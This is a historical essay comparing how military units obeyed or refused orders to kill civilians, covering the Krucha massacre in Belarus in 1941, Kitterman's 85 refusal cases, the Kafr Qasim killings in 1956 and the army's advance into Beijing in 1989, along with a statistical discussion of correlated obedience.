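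A messenger brought Nöll the order by word of mouth. He discussed it with the company's other leaders, decided to ignore it and asked for written confirmation, hoping that none would come. The confirmation came after two or three days. Nöll asked for volunteers and got none. He then told his first sergeant, Emil Zimber, to carry out the killings, and retreated to his office.

Nöll had tried to evade the order, which could work only as long as Commichau did not press him. When the written order arrived, he had to refuse openly or give in. He avoided the shooting himself by staying in his office, but left his company available to carry it out. A commander who withdraws only himself may save nobody, as General Xu Qinxian's refusal in China in 1989 also showed.

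### The killing at Krucha

Third Company was stationed in the village of Krucha. Beorn dates the massacre there to 10 October. Zimber assembled a platoon that had just returned from an overnight operation and read out the order. The men were indignant. Zimber told them, "We can't change anything. Orders are orders." He assigned some of them to shoot, some to guard the victims and the rest to clear the houses and seal off the village.

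The soldiers took the Jews to a small square and then led them in groups of four or five to a place in the forest about 200 metres away. The people in the square could hear the shots and screams and begged the soldiers not to shoot them. Zimber supervised at the execution site and apparently killed some of the wounded himself.

The number of victims is uncertain. Beorn's article gives a minimum of 150 men, women and children, while the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's case study gives 114. The sources also differ on who took part. Beorn wrote in 2011 that the company had no help from other organisations, but the later case study mentions local police, as well as civilians who killed wounded people and took the victims' belongings.

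At least a few soldiers got out of the shooting. A sergeant called Leopold W. heard about it beforehand and asked Zimber to leave him out, saying it "wasn't my thing" and enough others would do it voluntarily. Zimber excused him. Private Wilhelm Magel and another sergeant, a theologian, discussed how to avoid shooting on the way to the forest. When they asked Zimber to relieve them, he agreed to do so once the next pair arrived, so they still had to fire once. Magel said he closed his eyes and did not aim. Their target was still standing, and Zimber had a local policeman shoot the man. The two soldiers went back to guard the people in the square.

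If the soldier who described Nöll's appeal remembered it correctly, Leopold W. was wrong about the volunteers, because nobody came forward. Yet most of the men did what Zimber told them. If Nöll had left the decision to his men, there might have been no massacre that day. They were too reluctant to volunteer, but few asked to be excused. The order upset Zimber, the platoon leaders and other sergeants, and at least one of them said that such a thing could not be done. But everyone in the chain from Nöll to the platoon passed the order on or carried it out.

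The men spoke little that evening, and nobody told the others what he personally had done. Such silence can help keep a unit obedient, because a man who hates what he has done cannot tell how many of his comrades feel the same. One soldier recalled everyone saying that they would never do such a thing again. But Craig Sorvillo (2014), reviewing Beorn's book *Marching into Darkness*, reports that Beorn found the units he studied became more involved in the killing as they had more contact with atrocities and Nazi ideology.

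### The trial and the testimony

A court in Darmstadt tried Nöll and Zimber in 1954 and sentenced them to four and three years in prison. After a retrial in 1956, it reduced the sentences to three and two years. It convicted both men as accessories to at least 15 killings, since German courts usually counted only the victims whose deaths they could reasonably prove. Commichau had died in the war, and the case study mentions no proceedings against Kuhls. The only known consequence for Sibille was that his fellow officers thought him too soft.

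The judgment, which the museum has translated, relied on Article 47 of the German Military Penal Code, which made a subordinate punishable for carrying out an order he knew was meant to bring about a crime. The judges concluded that Nöll had known this since the First World War and had obeyed out of fear, though not fear for his life. He may have worried about being reported, seeming weak or being taken for a political enemy. They also thought he could have argued with Commichau, whose headquarters were close enough for the company's supply squad to walk there and back in a day.

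Nearly all the testimony dates from ten years or more after the massacre. The main source for Sibille's refusal is his own letter of February 1953, and one passage of the case study says only that he "reportedly" refused. Commichau was no longer alive to contradict him, and Sibille, as a former Nazi Party member, had good reason to want such a story on record. But if his company had killed Jews, drawing a prosecutor's attention to it would have been reckless, since any of his former soldiers might have talked. The judges also accepted his account of the telephone calls. Sibille therefore probably did refuse, though he may have embellished the dialogue over the years.

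The soldiers' accounts of their own reluctance deserve more suspicion. German law treated a killing as murder only if the killer had certain "base motives", such as racial hatred. Beorn notes that former soldiers were therefore very careful to avoid any hint of racism. Some of Nöll's men may have been less disgusted in 1941 than they claimed in the 1950s. But the company clerk also remembered men who thought the order brutal but necessary, and he had no obvious reason to invent this.

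### What three companies can and cannot establish

In each company, the commander's choice almost entirely determined whether the men obeyed. If we count any role in the operation as obedience, nearly all the men in Second and Third Company obeyed and nobody in First Company did. The intraclass correlation, ρ, was therefore close to 1, and the men of all three companies together gave the victims little more protection than three people deciding independently would have.

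Because Sibille refused the order, his men never had to decide whether to kill, so his refusal does not show that they were more humane than Nöll's. If the two commanders had exchanged companies, First Company might well have carried out a massacre and Third Company might have killed nobody. This fits Beorn's argument, as Sorvillo summarises it, that leadership and a unit's culture did much to determine whether soldiers took part in genocide.

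But the commanders were not assigned to their companies at random, and they received the order in somewhat different ways. Commichau personally pressed Sibille by telephone, while Nöll dealt with a messenger and a written order. That difference should have made refusal easier for Nöll, so it can't explain why Sibille was the one who refused.

A more serious problem is that Kuhls may have helped bring about the order. The regimental adjutant testified that the whole regiment believed Kuhls had influenced Commichau on this matter. If he had, only Sibille and Nöll were responding to an order from outside, which leaves only two companies to compare.

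Even three decisions would be too few to estimate how often commanders refuse. One refusal in three is statistically compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. It is also weak evidence about whether units tend to act alike. If each commander has a one-in-three chance of refusing and the three decide independently, they will give different answers two times in three. If some shared pressure makes all three act alike half the time, and they decide independently otherwise, they will still give different answers one time in three. The case shows only that companies under the same order do not always act together.

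Sibille's refusal did not stop the killing in the other two areas. The Darmstadt judges thought an energetic refusal by Zimber might have led Nöll to refuse too, and that protests from two of his three company commanders might have brought Commichau "to his senses". Or, they thought, the regiment's commander might have stepped in after Kuhls reported his shootings on 9 October. The judges were speculating, and they wanted to show that the defendants had alternatives, but their reasoning suggests how one refusal might have led to others.

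We also do not know how much Sibille's refusal achieved in his own area. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's case study does not record whether another unit later killed the people he had refused to shoot. According to its notes, some 190,000 Jews had been murdered in Belarus by the end of 1941, most of them by units under Nebe's command.

### Kitterman's 85 refusals

Kitterman's 85 cases of refusal show that Sibille was not unusual in going unpunished. The cases come mainly from the files of West German prosecutors and their central office for Nazi crimes in Ludwigsburg. The refusers came from the army, police and SS, including the mobile killing units, and from the civilian occupation authorities.

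In 41 of the cases the refuser gave no personal reason. Twenty-three refusers cited conscience, religion or humanity, and 15 considered the killings illegal. Seven expected emotional harm, seven said the task was outside their profession or role, and two thought the killings politically harmful. Some gave more than one reason.

Most refused outright, but many used a procedure or an excuse that their superiors would recognise. Thirteen asked for a transfer, resisted one or resigned, ten protested to a superior, and another ten argued that executions were not their unit's job. Only six relied on legal grounds or official exemptions. One police major demanded to see a court's sentence against the people he was to execute, and wanted a judge and a prosecutor present.

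The consequences were mostly mild:

| Consequence | Cases | Share of the 85 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 57.6% |
| Reprimand, or a threat not carried out | 15 | 17.6% |
| Transfer to another unit or back to Germany | 14 | 16.5% |
| Demotion or no further promotion | 7 | 8.2% |
| House arrest or investigation, later dropped | 5 | 5.9% |
| Lesser task, such as guarding the site or digging pits | 4 | 4.7% |
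| Combat unit as punishment | 3 | 3.5% |
| Resignation or removal from post | 3 | 3.5% |
| Unit broken up | 2 | 2.4% |
| Concentration camp | 1 | 1.2% |

Some men appear in more than one row. Jäger's earlier study of 103 cases, many of them the same, had similar results. In 54 cases nothing happened to the refuser, and in 35 he received only a reprimand, a transfer or something similar. Witnesses claimed serious harm in the other 14, but some of these claims proved false, and in other cases the man had been punished for something else.

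At least twelve officers refused on behalf of their whole units, and an officer who did so could lose his unit. One of the units broken up was Friedrich Dern's battalion in the Waffen-SS, the SS's own army. In the summer of 1941, one of his companies had to shoot Jews and Poles, and its lieutenant told Dern that he would not make his men do so again. Dern informed headquarters in Berlin that the battalion would carry out no more executions. A few days later, headquarters dissolved it and sent its four companies to other commanders, who had made no such promise. Dern received a reprimand, but by December he had a new battalion. If his refusal was the reason for the breakup, headquarters had dealt with it without punishing anyone severely.

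Men could also refuse together. Walter Entrich, a police commander in Ukraine, and his superior, Helmut Riebstein, expected an order to kill the 450 Jews still living in one district and agreed in advance to refuse it. When an SS leader asked Entrich in late 1943 to carry out the killings, he said no, and Riebstein backed him. Their agreement helped the victims because Entrich already knew that his superior would support him.

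Support from superiors did not always last. In 1941 a police officer in occupied Poland asked his headquarters whether he had to execute Jews and prisoners of war. His general, Riege, said that the Order Police were not hangmen for the SS. According to Riege's chief of staff, who testified in 1964, even Himmler agreed that Order Police units should not take part in executions. Within two months Riege was transferred to Prague. The following summer, the Order Police's Battalion 101 was shooting Jews at Józefów.

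### Why Hornig was punished

Lieutenant Hornig was the only man in Kitterman's table who went to a concentration camp. He had explained to his men why he would not shoot 780 Soviet prisoners of war. A lawyer and a Catholic, he told them that shooting defenceless people was a crime and resembled the methods of the Soviet secret police.

The SS and Police Court had Hornig arrested in May 1942. It charged him with disobedience and, more seriously, with *Wehrkraftzersetzung*, or undermining the fighting spirit of his troops. He based his defence on Article 47, which the Darmstadt court later used against Nöll. The SS court convicted him only of *Wehrkraftzersetzung* and sentenced him to three or four years in prison. A second trial in March 1945 raised the sentence to six or seven years. Himmler signed neither sentence, so Hornig remained in Buchenwald under a form of investigative arrest until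 the end of the war, keeping his rank and officer's pay.

Kitterman concludes that Hornig suffered for teaching his men that they could refuse illegal orders, rather than for his own refusal. The verdict supports this conclusion, as does the lighter treatment of other officers who kept their units out of executions. When Sibille refused, his men stayed out of the killing because he was their commander, and a new commander could have sent them to do it. Hornig had given his men a reason to refuse under any commander. His teaching was dangerous to the regime because it could spread, and the law allowed severe punishment for it. German courts sentenced at least 5,000 soldiers to death for *Wehrkraftzersetzung* during the war, according to the notes to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's case study, though the offence covered much more than speeches like Hornig's.

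Hornig's conviction is consistent with Browning's observation that the authorities tolerated men who refused on their own but prosecuted those who recruited others to join them. However, one conviction cannot establish a general policy, and much of what we know about the case comes from Hornig himself.

### Whether the killers believed they had a choice

After the war, many defendants claimed they would have been shot for refusing. No historian or court has found a proven case of such an execution. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *A Wehrmacht Battalion and Its Orders, Fall 1941* says there is no reliable evidence that German soldiers or police were killed for refusing to kill civilians. Executed men could not testify, so the refusers we know about are mostly survivors. But hundreds of defendants and their lawyers had strong reason to find even one such execution, and their failure to do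 so is good evidence that executions were at most very rare.

This is weaker evidence of what men believed in 1941. Kitterman writes that soldiers, SS men and police commonly thought disobedience would endanger their lives or their families. A man who expects to be shot for refusing will behave the same way whether or not he is right. Most of the known refusers were officers who could appeal to superiors, so they may also have had the least to fear. If a major was transferred for refusing, a private could not safely assume the same would happen to him.

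Some of the danger was real. In one of Kitterman's cases, a drunken officer drew his pistol on two men who refused to shoot twenty women and children, and they had to raise their rifles to defend themselves. Hornig's years in Buchenwald were a serious punishment, even if the formal charge was something else. His case also exposes a weakness in the Darmstadt judgment, where the judges reasoned that Nöll had no need to fear a court-martial because the order was illegal and did not bind him. Hornig made the same legal argument to a court in Nazi Germany and still spent the rest of the war in a camp.

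At Krucha, however, the men's behaviour suggests that not all of them expected to die for refusing. Leopold W., Magel and the theologian all asked Zimber to excuse them, and he did. They probably wouldn't have asked if they had thought he might have them shot for it. Admittedly, asking a sergeant for another task was much less dangerous than telling a major that his order was criminal. In Battalion 101, Trapp's offer should have removed much of this fear, but most of the men assigned to shoot still did so. Duress, real or imagined, therefore can't be the whole explanation. Felix Römer's research on recorded conversations among German prisoners of war, cited in the notes to the museum's case study, suggests that peer pressure and loyalty to the small unit were also important. The prisoners didn't know they were being recorded, so they had less reason than defendants to make excuses.

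Where soldiers did believe that refusal meant death, the belief itself could lead men in distant units to obey the same order without any contact between them, even if it was false. Each unpunished refusal was evidence against the belief, but only for those who heard of it. Nöll's men were stationed in a different place from Sibille's. When Zimber told Nöll's men that nothing could be changed, another commander in their own battalion was, by Sibille's account, refusing the same order.

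## One curfew order to several platoons, Kafr Qasim 1956

On 29 October 1956, the first day of Israel's war with Egypt in Sinai, Israeli border police shot dead 47 Arab citizens of Israel in the village of Kafr Qasim. Most were coming home from work and did not know a curfew had begun. Other platoons enforced the same curfew in neighbouring villages that evening, under the same order to shoot, and two people died there. The platoon leaders had heard the order from the same major a few hours earlier. He had less time to press them than Major Commichau had with his three company commanders in Belarus, and most of the platoon leaders quietly ignored him.

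### How the order changed on its way down

Kafr Qasim lay close to the Jordanian border in the Triangle, a group of Arab villages that Israel kept under military government. The villages already had a nightly curfew. The army feared that Jordan would join the war, so the brigade commander, Colonel Issachar Shadmi, moved the start of the curfew to 5 p.m. According to The Conversation's *Remembering the Palestinians murdered at Kafr Qasim six decades ago*, he decided this at 1 p.m., when many villagers were out in the fields.

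According to *מזיכרון להכרה* ("From Memory to Recognition"), a lesson plan for Israeli schools (Refaeli, 2019), Shadmi told Major Shmuel Malinki, who commanded a border police battalion, to enforce the curfew by opening fire instead of making arrests. Malinki testified that when he asked about workers who would come home without having heard of the curfew, Shadmi answered "Allah yarhamu", Arabic for "God have mercy on him", which people say of the dead.

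Shadmi denied that they had discussed the workers. A commission of inquiry believed him but declined to explain why, according to the Akevot Institute, an Israeli research centre. Shadmi later claimed that he had ordered courteous treatment of law-abiding Arabs. Orbach (2013), in *Black Flag at a Crossroads*, a study of the trial, regards this as an excuse made up afterwards.

Malinki then briefed his company and platoon commanders. He read out that no resident could leave home during the curfew, that anyone who did would be shot, and that there would be no arrests. What he read included nothing about people trying to return home.

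Malinki's officers asked about what the order left unclear. Captain Yehuda Frankental asked what to do with the wounded, and Malinki said there would be none, which the officers took to mean that there would only be dead. Lieutenant Arye Menashes asked about women and children. "Without sentiment," Malinki said. When Menashes asked about people returning from work, the deputy battalion commander tried to intervene, but Malinki answered that they would be treated like everyone else and repeated "Allah yarhamu". The officers probably hoped for a milder answer, but they got an explicit order to kill people who could not have known they were breaking the curfew.

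Malinki also let his officers know that some deaths would be welcome. Captain Haim Levy, one of his company commanders, testified that he had heard it was "desirable" to have some fatalities. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases court documents from Kafr Kassem massacre* attributes the remark to Malinki, while *Transcripts of Kafr Qasem massacre trial revealed* (Aderet, 2022) attributes it to Shadmi. Both may be right, since Malinki repeatedly quoted Shadmi at the briefing.

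### The killing in Kafr Qasim

Lieutenant Gavriel Dahan led the platoon at Kafr Qasim, which belonged to Levy's company. He divided his men into squads of three or four. According to Refaeli, Dahan told them to shoot to kill anyone they saw outdoors after five o'clock, including women and children.

A sergeant told the village head about the new curfew at 4.30 p.m. The village head replied that 400 workers were outside the village and that he had no way to tell them. The sergeant said that bringing them back was his responsibility. Twenty minutes later Dahan radioed that his platoon was ready.

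The workers came back on foot, on bicycles, and in carts and trucks. In most cases a squad stopped them, made them get down, checked that they were from Kafr Qasim and opened fire. Saleh Khalil Issa, who was 18, survived by pretending to be dead among the bodies. He told CounterPunch (2008) that he heard the policemen ask each new group the same question before shooting.

Dahan drove around the village in a jeep and reported the deaths by radio. His first message was "one less". The last two were "15 less" and "many less, hard to count". Levy picked up the last two and passed them to Malinki, who ordered an immediate ceasefire and restraint throughout the area. The killing had lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

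At his trial Dahan blamed one of his squads. According to The Jerusalem Post, he testified that he had told the men on the western side to let people through, and later found at least thirty dead there. He called the policeman in charge hot-tempered and careless with his weapon. His testimony contradicts the orders Refaeli describes, and Dahan was defending himself against a murder charge. But the shooting does seem to have been concentrated. Most of it took place at a fork in the road at the western entrance, and prosecutors charged only Malinki, Dahan and the members of two squads. Another survivor, Mohammed Arabi, heard a different group of policemen arguing about whether to let his truck go home.

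### What the other platoons did

Refaeli counts seven platoons in the area, of which only Dahan's carried out the order as given. Rothschild, in *'Bad apple' narrative still rotten 57 years after Kafr Qasim Massacre*, counts eight officers who received it and also names Dahan as the only one who obeyed. The conduct of five officers is known in some detail:

| Officer | Villages | Treatment of returning workers | Deaths |
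|---|---|---|---|
| Frankental (company commander) | Taybeh, Qalansuwa | No firing before 6.30 p.m.; workers escorted home even after that | 1, in Taybeh |
| Menashes | Tira | Let them in with a warning; only he could give the order to fire | 1 |
| Binyamin Kol | Jaljulya | Fired in the air and shouted at them to hurry home | None known |
| Nimrod Lampert | Kafr Bara | Told his men to spare them | None known |
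| Dahan | Kafr Qasim | Squads shot them on arrival | 47 |

Refaeli also credits Menashes with the restraint shown in Jaljulya and Kafr Bara. CounterPunch reports, however, that Kol and Lampert told the newspaper Haaretz in 2008 that they had been in charge there. Refaeli places all 49 deaths in Kafr Qasim, whereas the Akevot Institute places two of them, a man and a boy, in Taybeh and Tira. If the institute is right, the common statement that nobody died in the other villages is wrong, and the restraint of Frankental and Menashes did not protect everyone.

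Frankental thought the order illegal and replaced it with one of his own. The delay he imposed would alone have kept his men out of the massacre, because Malinki had called off the shooting by about the time they would have been allowed to start. Menashes kept the decision to fire for himself, so no squad leader could begin a massacre without his order. Because Dahan gave that decision to small groups, a single willing squad was enough to begin one.

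Kol was a Jewish refugee from Germany. During the pogrom of November 1938, a Nazi policeman had warned him to run home fast, and Kol shouted much the same words in Arabic at the checkpoint. Lampert said he had understood Malinki's order as an order to murder people in cold blood. Neither man seems to have told Malinki that he would disobey. Like Sibille in Belarus, they kept their whole platoons out of the killing, but they evaded the order, while Sibille had openly refused.

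The same order can therefore produce different levels of obedience when junior leaders have room to interpret it. But the seven platoons did not all decide independently, because Frankental's instructions covered at least two villages. The officers had also heard one another's questions at the briefing, so a man with doubts could tell that others shared them.

News from other villages could also make men more willing to obey. Kol testified that when he heard the number of dead in Kafr Qasim was growing, he felt "envious" of Dahan. He had already let his workers through, or was about to, yet he felt that Dahan was the one doing his duty. Had the evening gone on longer, reports of obedience elsewhere might have led some of the others to obey too.

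A platoon's refusal could also protect a village here, unlike at Józefów, where other policemen did the refusers' share of the killing. Each platoon controlled its own village, and nobody had time to send a replacement. If each of seven platoons had a one-in-seven chance of obeying and decided independently, the chance of a massacre in at least one village would be about 66%, but the chance of massacres in all seven would be less than one in 800,000. If they all acted alike, both chances would be 14%. The average number of villages attacked would be one in either case.

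### What else differed between the villages

Dahan, Kol and Lampert served under the same company commander, so Levy's leadership cannot explain the difference between them. Their men came from the same battalion, and the Border Police recruited largely from groups that the army had turned away, including new immigrants and Druze. The historian Tom Segev, cited in CounterPunch, attributes the obedience at Kafr Qasim to the general racism of Israeli society at the time. That racism may help explain why policemen were able to shoot, but it does not explain the difference between the platoons, because the policemen in Jaljulya came from the same society.

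The number of workers arriving is harder to rule out as an explanation. About 400 people from Kafr Qasim were outside the village, and they returned in waves along a main road. Workers also reached the checkpoints in Jaljulya and Kafr Bara after five o'clock, so Kol and Lampert did have to decide whether to shoot, but neither man's account includes the number he let through. A platoon can let three cyclists pass more easily than truck after truck. And once Dahan's men had shot the first group, letting the next one pass would have meant admitting that the first killings were unnecessary.

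Nobody assigned the leaders to the villages at random, either. But the differences in numbers and timing would have to be very large to explain 47 deaths in one village and none in the two others under the same captain, and Dahan's instructions to his squads are a much simpler explanation.

### Whether evasion works only when nobody is checking

Malinki was elsewhere, and an officer who wanted to disobey only had to let people walk home for an hour or so, until nobody was left outside to shoot. Captain Nöll's evasion in Belarus had ended as soon as Commichau confirmed the order, but Kol and Lampert never received a second order. If Malinki had demanded bodies from each village the next day, some of the officers who evaded the first order might have killed people.

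The events at Kafr Bara count somewhat against this objection. Levy came to the village in person and asked Lampert whether it was true that nobody had been killed there, since people had been killed elsewhere. Lampert asked whether he should take people out of their homes and shoot them, and Levy evidently let the matter rest. By then the villagers were indoors, so Lampert could present his disobedience as a curfew that had worked. Levy's check was also mild. He had passed on the order but seems to have left his platoon leaders to use their own judgement, and a captain determined to have people killed would not have been satisfied with Lampert's answer.

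In Kafr Qasim, closer supervision would probably have saved lives. Malinki had told his officers to shoot, but he apparently wanted a few deaths in each village, not dozens in one, and he stopped the killing as soon as he learned how many were dead. Dahan was able to kill so many people partly because the reports reached Malinki late. Whether closer supervision makes a massacre more or less likely depends on what the superior wants.

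### The records released in 2022

The court heard part of the evidence behind closed doors. In 2022, after the historian Adam Raz had spent five years seeking access, a military court released most of the remaining transcripts. They mainly concern a secret plan called Mole, which the Akevot Institute's *Plan Mole* reconstructs from the testimony. If war broke out, the police were to impose a curfew on the border villages, arrest some of the men, confiscate vehicles and working animals, and move the inhabitants further into Israel. Malinki received the plan five days before the massacre and briefed his officers on it. The night before the massacre he learned that his superiors had not approved it in full, and the next day the curfew was the only part of the plan his battalion carried out.

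The written plan did not provide for expulsion to Jordan or contain rules on opening fire. But several officers understood that they were to leave the eastern side of the villages open so people could flee across the border. Dahan testified that his company commander had told him outright that the intention was to get rid of the Arab population. Levy said that shooting curfew-breakers would frighten others into leaving.

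This background makes the order easier to understand, since men who expected to empty the villages had less reason to care about the people in them. But it does not explain why Dahan's platoon behaved differently. Yeshayahu Leizerovic, who led the platoon in Taybeh, had drawn the same conclusion about the open eastern side, but his company commander, Frankental, had told his men to hold their fire. The defendants also had reason to describe a wider policy, because it made them look less like murderers acting on their own.

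According to The Jerusalem Post, the transcripts also mention directives to let returning residents into their homes after an early curfew. If the platoon leaders knew of them, the officers who showed restraint could cite an official instruction, and Dahan had less excuse. In his Haaretz article *Israeli Soldiers in 1956 Kafr Qasem Massacre Believed They Were Doing the Right Thing* (2022), Segev found the transcripts shocking but thought they added little to what historians already knew. The summary of the plan and Malinki's written orders for it remain sealed.

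### The trial and the black flag

Eleven border policemen stood trial before a military court from March 1957. In October 1958 it convicted eight of them, including Malinki and Dahan, and acquitted three. The presiding judge, Benjamin Halevy, held that soldiers need not examine the legality of every order, but must disobey one that is manifestly unlawful. The unlawfulness must be obvious to an ordinary soldier without a lawyer's help and, in words that Al-Monitor (2016) quotes, "wave like a black flag over the given order". Orbach argues that the doctrine grew largely out of the courtroom fight between the two main lawyers.

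The court rejected Dahan's claim that he had no choice, partly because other officers had received the same order and disobeyed it. But the evidence also shows a difficulty with the black flag test, because a soldier can miss the flag when his superiors and comrades treat an order as normal, which is when the victims most need him to see it. Lampert saw at once that the order was murderous. Levy, who had heard the same briefing, testified that he now found it unreasonable to shoot people who did not know about a curfew, but "at the time, I thought it was reasonable."

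The punishments were light. The court sentenced Malinki to 17 years and Dahan to 15. On appeal, judges reduced these terms to 14 and 10 years, and gave the squad leader Shalom Ofer 10 years and the other five men three each. The chief of staff and the president shortened the sentences again, and all eight were free by November 1959, about thirteen months after the verdict. Malinki later took charge of security at Israel's nuclear research centre, and the city of Ramle put Dahan in charge of Arab affairs. A separate court acquitted Shadmi of the killings but fined him a token sum for changing the curfew without the military governor's written authority.

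Lampert, who had spared the workers at Kafr Bara, said his fellow officers were angry with him for not doing what they had done, and that he received telephone threats for two years after the trial. Both he and Kol recalled feeling ashamed in court of having disobeyed. The judgment required future soldiers to refuse such an order, but an officer who saw what happened to these men could reasonably have concluded that obeying was safer.

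## The army units sent into Beijing, 1989

On the night of 3 June 1989, Chinese soldiers shot their way through Beijing to Tiananmen Square, which students calling for political reform had occupied for weeks. They killed hundreds of people, and by some estimates thousands. Two weeks earlier the army had tried to reach the square without shooting and had failed. Between the two attempts, the general commanding one of its best units lost his post for declining to lead it, and on the night itself several other commanders seem to have held back. But the leadership had sent so many units towards the square that it could do without any one of them, whereas at Kafr Qasim an officer who ignored his order could protect a whole village because his was the only platoon there.

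### The first advance and the withdrawal

Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, decided on martial law at a meeting in his home on 17 May. According to the 8964 Museum, which documents the protests, the party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, was the only person there who opposed it. The historian Joseph Torigian writes in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (2026) that Zhao accepted the decision but would not enforce it himself. On 18 May Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, through which the party commands the army, passed the order to military leaders. The first force was to number 50,000, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025).

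*Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) describes the troops' arrival using internal army documents and interviews with former soldiers. Residents had heard that the troops were coming, and from 19 May tens of thousands of them blocked the main junctions. Chen Guang, a 17-year-old soldier from rural Henan, was in a convoy of 10,000 men that came to a halt on Chang'an Avenue, the main road to the square. For three days people brought the soldiers food, took them to toilets and argued with them on the way there and back.

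The soldiers in these convoys had not refused any orders. Officers were telling at least some units not to fire first, and the trucks could not move without soldiers shooting people or running them over. Their restraint is an example of what Manski calls correlated effects, because the convoys had similar instructions and faced similar crowds.

The commanders feared losing the soldiers' loyalty, so they ordered them out of the city. Chen remembered soldiers and students crying, and soldiers writing their addresses in the students' notebooks.

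The troops then spent about ten days in camps on the outskirts, studying Deng's speeches and hearing that a small minority was trying to overthrow the party. Li Xiaoming, a radar officer in the 116th Division of the 39th Group Army, told Wang (2003), in *Living with the shame*, that his division camped at a military airfield with guards on every gate and that its only news came from the army's own newspaper. Even so, on 31 May General Yang Baibing told officers that the men were "baffled" that so many members of the public had joined the demonstrations.

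### The armed advance of 3 and 4 June

The order for the second advance, quoted by Probe International (2025), was for the troops to enter the city on 3 June and "advance towards their targets". That afternoon, Li's unit heard that it must enforce martial law by any means and reach the square by 4 June. This time, nobody added that the people's army would never fire on the people. Some units swore oaths in blood.

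Permission to shoot came separately. Wu Renhua, a historian who took part in the protests, told Jacobs and Buckley that the leaders approved live fire at about 9.30 or 10 p.m. Officers passed the permission on by word of mouth, without making clear whether soldiers were to shoot into the air or into the crowd, and it probably never reached some units.

Wang Yongli, who was riding with the 38th Group Army, saw civilians throw bricks and bottles and attack vehicles with iron bars. The soldiers, frightened and furious, shot first into the air and later into the crowd. "No one said to shoot," he recalled. If he is right, the firing there spread from soldier to soldier. But the leadership had already given them loaded rifles and no other means of moving a crowd. According to a later armed police report, the troops had lacked tear gas, shields and helmets.

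The government justified the operation by saying that the army was suppressing a "counterrevolutionary rebellion". Wu (2018) rejects this claim in *Key Questions About the June 4 Massacre* as an excuse made up to fit the killing. Some residents did attack soldiers, but the leadership had decided on martial law more than two weeks earlier.

### How many soldiers and how many dead

Wu also produced the best count of the troops, and explained his method to Cao (2016) in *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre*. After the massacre, the authorities published books praising decorated soldiers but identified their units only by five-digit codes. Wu matched the codes to real units by reading veterans' online forums, sometimes under a false identity. He identified 19 formations, including 14 of the 24 group armies into which the army's ground forces were divided. They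 came from four of the country's military regions, along with airborne troops and armed police.

Only parts of these formations entered Beijing. Wu estimates the total at about 200,000 soldiers and thinks this is fairly accurate, but he had no internal deployment reports to check it against. Jacobs and Buckley give a range of 180,000 to 250,000.

The number of dead is much less certain. The party put it at 200, including 36 students, and said that 23 soldiers and armed police had died, according to Wortzel's *The Tiananmen Massacre Remembered at 30 Years* (2019). Jacobs and Buckley report a government estimate of 300, many of them soldiers, and other estimates of civilian deaths ranging from hundreds to more than 1,000. The historian Timothy Brook, who collected hospital reports and interviewed dozens of witnesses for *Quelling the People*, concluded that soldiers killed 2,000 to 3,000 people,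 according to the book's description on PaperBackSwap. Firstpost's *Trial video of Chinese general who refused to kill youths* (2025) mentions unattributed claims of up to 10,000.

By 2016 the Tiananmen Mothers, a group of bereaved families, had confirmed 202 victims by name. The true number is almost certainly higher, because the group had to work against the authorities. Wu told Cao that he could not "just casually answer 2,000 or 3,000", and gave no total.

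### Which units did the shooting

The 38th Group Army became notorious for shooting bystanders as well as people who resisted its advance. The worst killing took place on the western part of Chang'an Avenue.

At the time many people blamed the 27th Group Army instead. *Tiananmen at 25 Years* (Byrne, 2014) includes a US military intelligence cable whose source had heard that men of the 27th were laughing and shooting at random, and that the 28th and 38th opposed them. The source himself discounted some of this as rumour. *I Still Have Flashbacks to That Night* (Radio Free Asia, 2018) reports a claim in British diplomatic files that the 27th had orders to "spare no-one". But *The Losses in Tiananmen Square*, an early account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, suggested that the authorities were encouraging people to blame the 27th for what the 38th had done.

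The 27th Army did enter Beijing, and nobody has shown that its soldiers killed no one. The 38th Army probably escaped some of the blame because its general was known to have refused his orders. People assumed that his soldiers would act on conscience as he had, although he no longer commanded them.

Even units in the same division could behave differently. Wu describes how the 1st Tank Division split in the second part of Cao's interview, *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre* (China Change, 2016). The division's chief of staff led two of its five regiments and repeatedly ordered them to force their way forward. They shot a student who tried to block them, and three of their tanks took part in the killing at the Liubukou junction, where Wu saw tanks drive into a column of students on the morning of 4 June, killing eleven. The division's commander and political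 commissar followed with the other three regiments, stopped when they met crowds, and reached the square only on 5 June. Wu says they killed nobody and believes they were unwilling to hurt people. They may also have faced more crowds or less pressure from above, but the split is hard to explain by training or background, which the regiments largely shared.

Nobody knows what share of the soldiers fired. Wu has identified more than 3,000 of the 200,000 by name, but in *Foreword to ‘The Martial Law Troops of June Fourth’* (Wu, 2017) he counts only two who have testified openly about the massacre. Even with others such as Chen Guang, who gave his name to journalists, far too few have spoken for anyone to estimate an obedience rate, let alone an intraclass correlation. Many soldiers were also in places where nobody expected them to shoot, so not firing did not necessarily mean refusing. There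 is better evidence about what commanders did, especially one of them.

### Xu Qinxian's refusal

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force of about 70,000 men based some 90 miles from Beijing. A six-hour video of his court martial appeared online on 25 November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990. Brook and Jeremy Brown, another historian of the crackdown, told The New York Times that they saw no reason to doubt the recording.

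The abridged English version in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) reduces several witnesses' statements to a sentence each, and Xu disputed parts of the testimony in court. But the outline of events is clear, because he admitted most of it.

On 18 May 1989 Xu was in a Beijing hospital, weak from a kidney stone he had passed the evening before. At about four in the afternoon he reported to the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region. Its political commissar, Liu Zhenhua, and its deputy commander told him to send 15,000 men with weapons and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, to arrive on 20 May. Xu first asked some practical questions, including what "other weapons" meant, and was told heavy machine guns.

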